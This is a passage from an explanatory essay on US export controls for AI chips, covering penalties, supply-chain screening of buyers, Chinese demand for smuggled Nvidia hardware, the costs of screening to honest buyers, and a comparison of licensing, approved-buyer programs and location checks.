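Legal penalties discourage suppliers from ignoring red flags. Suppose a server maker would earn 10 percent, or $3 million, on a $30 million order that needs a license. If it shipped without one and BIS later imposed the maximum civil penalty of twice the order's value, the company would owe $60 million. It would lose money on average if the chance of paying that penalty exceeded 5 percent. For a supplier that earned 50 percent on the order, the chance would have to exceed 25 percent. High margins therefore weaken the deterrent, though prison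 sentences and the loss of export privileges add to it.

Smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, according to CNAS. It estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of about $55 million. More recent prosecutions have changed the chance of a penalty, but nobody can calculate the current chance without knowing how many violations investigators miss.

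Since some prohibitions depend on what the seller knew, a company may also prefer not to ask. The rule against self-blinding is supposed to remove that advantage, but it works better when a manager writes "don't ask about the end user" in an email than when information simply stays in one department. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on the no-sale list in June 2025. Huang said he learned of this later but couldn't recall when. In an interview that November, he said the company had found no diversion to China.

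A whistleblower program could reveal information that a company's own reports leave out. CNAS proposes one modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. An engineer who knows the servers at a site are dummies would then have a financial reason to tell the government.

### When the buyer has buyers of its own

Huang told senators that the smuggling occurred "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times. A chip maker does lose track of its products when a server maker sells them to a distributor and the distributor resells them.

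The usual advice is for sellers to check their customer's customers, which works if each company in the supply chain passes on accurate information. If each of four companies has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that accurate details reach the manufacturer is 66 percent. A manufacturer can avoid most of that loss of accuracy by contacting the declared end user directly. The November 2026 rule goes one step further by requiring questions about a data center's own customers.

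But looking further down the supply chain does little against the second route in the CNAS model, where the cloud company is both the direct customer and the declared end user. The company has servers, staff and perhaps some honest customers, and it diverts only part of what it buys. The seller can trace the chain to its end without finding any false information. It is easier to catch such a company by counting its chips after delivery.

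CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes shortening the supply chain instead. Only certified distributors could make the initial sales, and only approved logistics companies, which would have to keep digital shipping records, could carry the chips. This should make it harder to repack servers in transit or send them through an unknown forwarder. It would also concentrate the trade in fewer companies, which would hurt small distributors and make a corrupt employee at a certified one more valuable to smugglers.

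### Where the demand goes

A Chinese AI company that can't buy smuggled chips can still rent chips abroad, buy those the United States allows, or use Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total supply, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Most of it comes from Chinese chip makers and foreign clouds, so even perfect screening of hardware sales would leave most of the supply in place.

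Events in 2025 suggest that buyers switch between legal and gray-market chips. In April the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Over the next three months, Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion worth of other restricted Nvidia chips, according to contracts seen by the *Financial Times*. Epoch says gray-market demand seemed to fall after the United States lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports, so it is unclear whether the decline lasted.

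When buyers rent chips instead of smuggling them, the United States loses less, because the machines remain outside China and the operator can cut off the customer. The November 2026 rule limits the largest rentals, and The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) reports that the new restrictions have largely cut Chinese AI labs off from newer, more powerful chips. If that is right, smuggled hardware has become more valuable, and sellers should expect more smuggling attempts.

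Among the alternatives, Huang has emphasized Chinese chips. He argued in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). He has also warned that they encourage competitors. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips.

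Yet China's progress so far is weak evidence that it can do without American chips. CNAS counted 22 notable models that were developed exclusively in China and whose training hardware was known, and only two were trained on Chinese chips. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told AFP in December 2026 that Chinese companies were still training on advanced Nvidia chips. The restrictions probably encourage Chinese chip makers, but the premium on smuggled chips shows that many buyers still prefer Nvidia's.

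### What screening costs honest buyers

In the arithmetic above, the seller questions 98 honest buyers to catch 16 diversions. If the questions take an afternoon, the burden is trivial. If they delay a cloud company's delivery of 2,000 H100s by three weeks, the company loses up to $2.5 million in rental income at $2.50 per chip-hour, while still paying for the empty hall and any loan that financed the purchase.

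Screening burdens small cloud companies more because much of the work is the same for any order. Suppose the lawyers, certified documents and site audit cost $50,000. That is less than 0.1 percent of a $70 million order but 10 percent of a $500,000 one. A large company can also reuse its documents for the next purchase, while a startup may buy only once a year. Strict screening can therefore give established cloud companies an advantage even if every seller applies the rules fairly.

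False alarms will also disproportionately affect companies with lawful ties to China. Suppose 100 of the 980 honest buyers have Chinese founders or investors, and the seller flags half of them. Those 50 would make up about half of all false alarms, though such companies are only a tenth of honest buyers. The headquarters test makes some questions about China unavoidable, but a seller can limit the harm by asking every customer about its ultimate parent and accepting a clear answer. Refusing every company with a Chinese name on its shareholder register would turn away many lawful buyers and miss a front company with a hired local director.

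The industry's main objection is that one company can't police a trade this complex. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He is right, and that is a reason to share information with the government and other sellers, but it doesn't excuse weak checks by the company with the most records. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's controls were probably those of a video game chip company.

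Governments in the affected countries also have to help catch diversion. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia said it would tighten its rules, but in November 2026 BIS still introduced a license requirement for it and four other countries. The European Commission had objected to an earlier form of country-based licensing, the AI Diffusion Rule, because it treated some EU members less favorably than others.

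### Screening compared with other controls

The main alternatives catch different diversions:

| Approach | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag screening | A buyer whose story has visible gaps | A well-prepared front, an insider, a change after delivery | Sellers and the honest buyers they question |
| Licensing by country | Problems in any order that names a covered country, even if the seller ignored them | An order that names an end user elsewhere or an exempt one | Every buyer in the country that has no exemption |
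| Approved-buyer programs | A company that can't withstand a detailed review | An approved company that later breaks its promises | Applicants, especially small ones |
| Location checks | Chips that leave the declared area or stop responding | Remote use by a restricted company | Chip makers, operators and inspectors |

Licensing lets BIS see orders from many sellers and compare them with intelligence that no seller has. It also takes the decision away from a company that profits from the sale. But BIS depends on the seller for most of the facts in the application. If the declared end user is false and the seller never checked, BIS may approve the sale based on the same false information. Licensing therefore works best as a second check after the seller's own screening.

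An approved-buyer program puts most of the screening into one thorough review of the buyer. BIS created one for data centers in 2024, letting approved operators receive chips without an individual license for each shipment. The November 2026 rule ended it, according to Holland & Knight, though BIS still approves certain recipients in the United Arab Emirates and chip designers elsewhere. Such a program suits a large operator that buys every few months but offers little to a startup with one order. The approval loses its value if nobody checks the operator again.

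CNAS suggests a lighter measure, in which sellers would notify BIS of every export, reexport or change of ownership of a controlled chip, but buyers wouldn't have to wait for permission. BIS could still notice if a company ordered 500 servers from each of four distributors that didn't know about the other orders. This would help when a buyer goes to another seller or a machine changes hands after delivery, which are two of screening's main weaknesses. It would work only if BIS had the staff and software to use the data. CNAS supported raising the agency's budget from $191 million to $313 million, partly to modernize its tools.

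Location checks can test the prediction a seller makes when it approves an order. If a seller shipped 10,000 chips to buyers it had cleared and 300 later turned up in the wrong country or could not be found, it could review those orders to see which signs it had missed and how many honest customers had shown the same signs. With enough such records, sellers could replace the invented error rates with measured ones, at least for chips that physically move.
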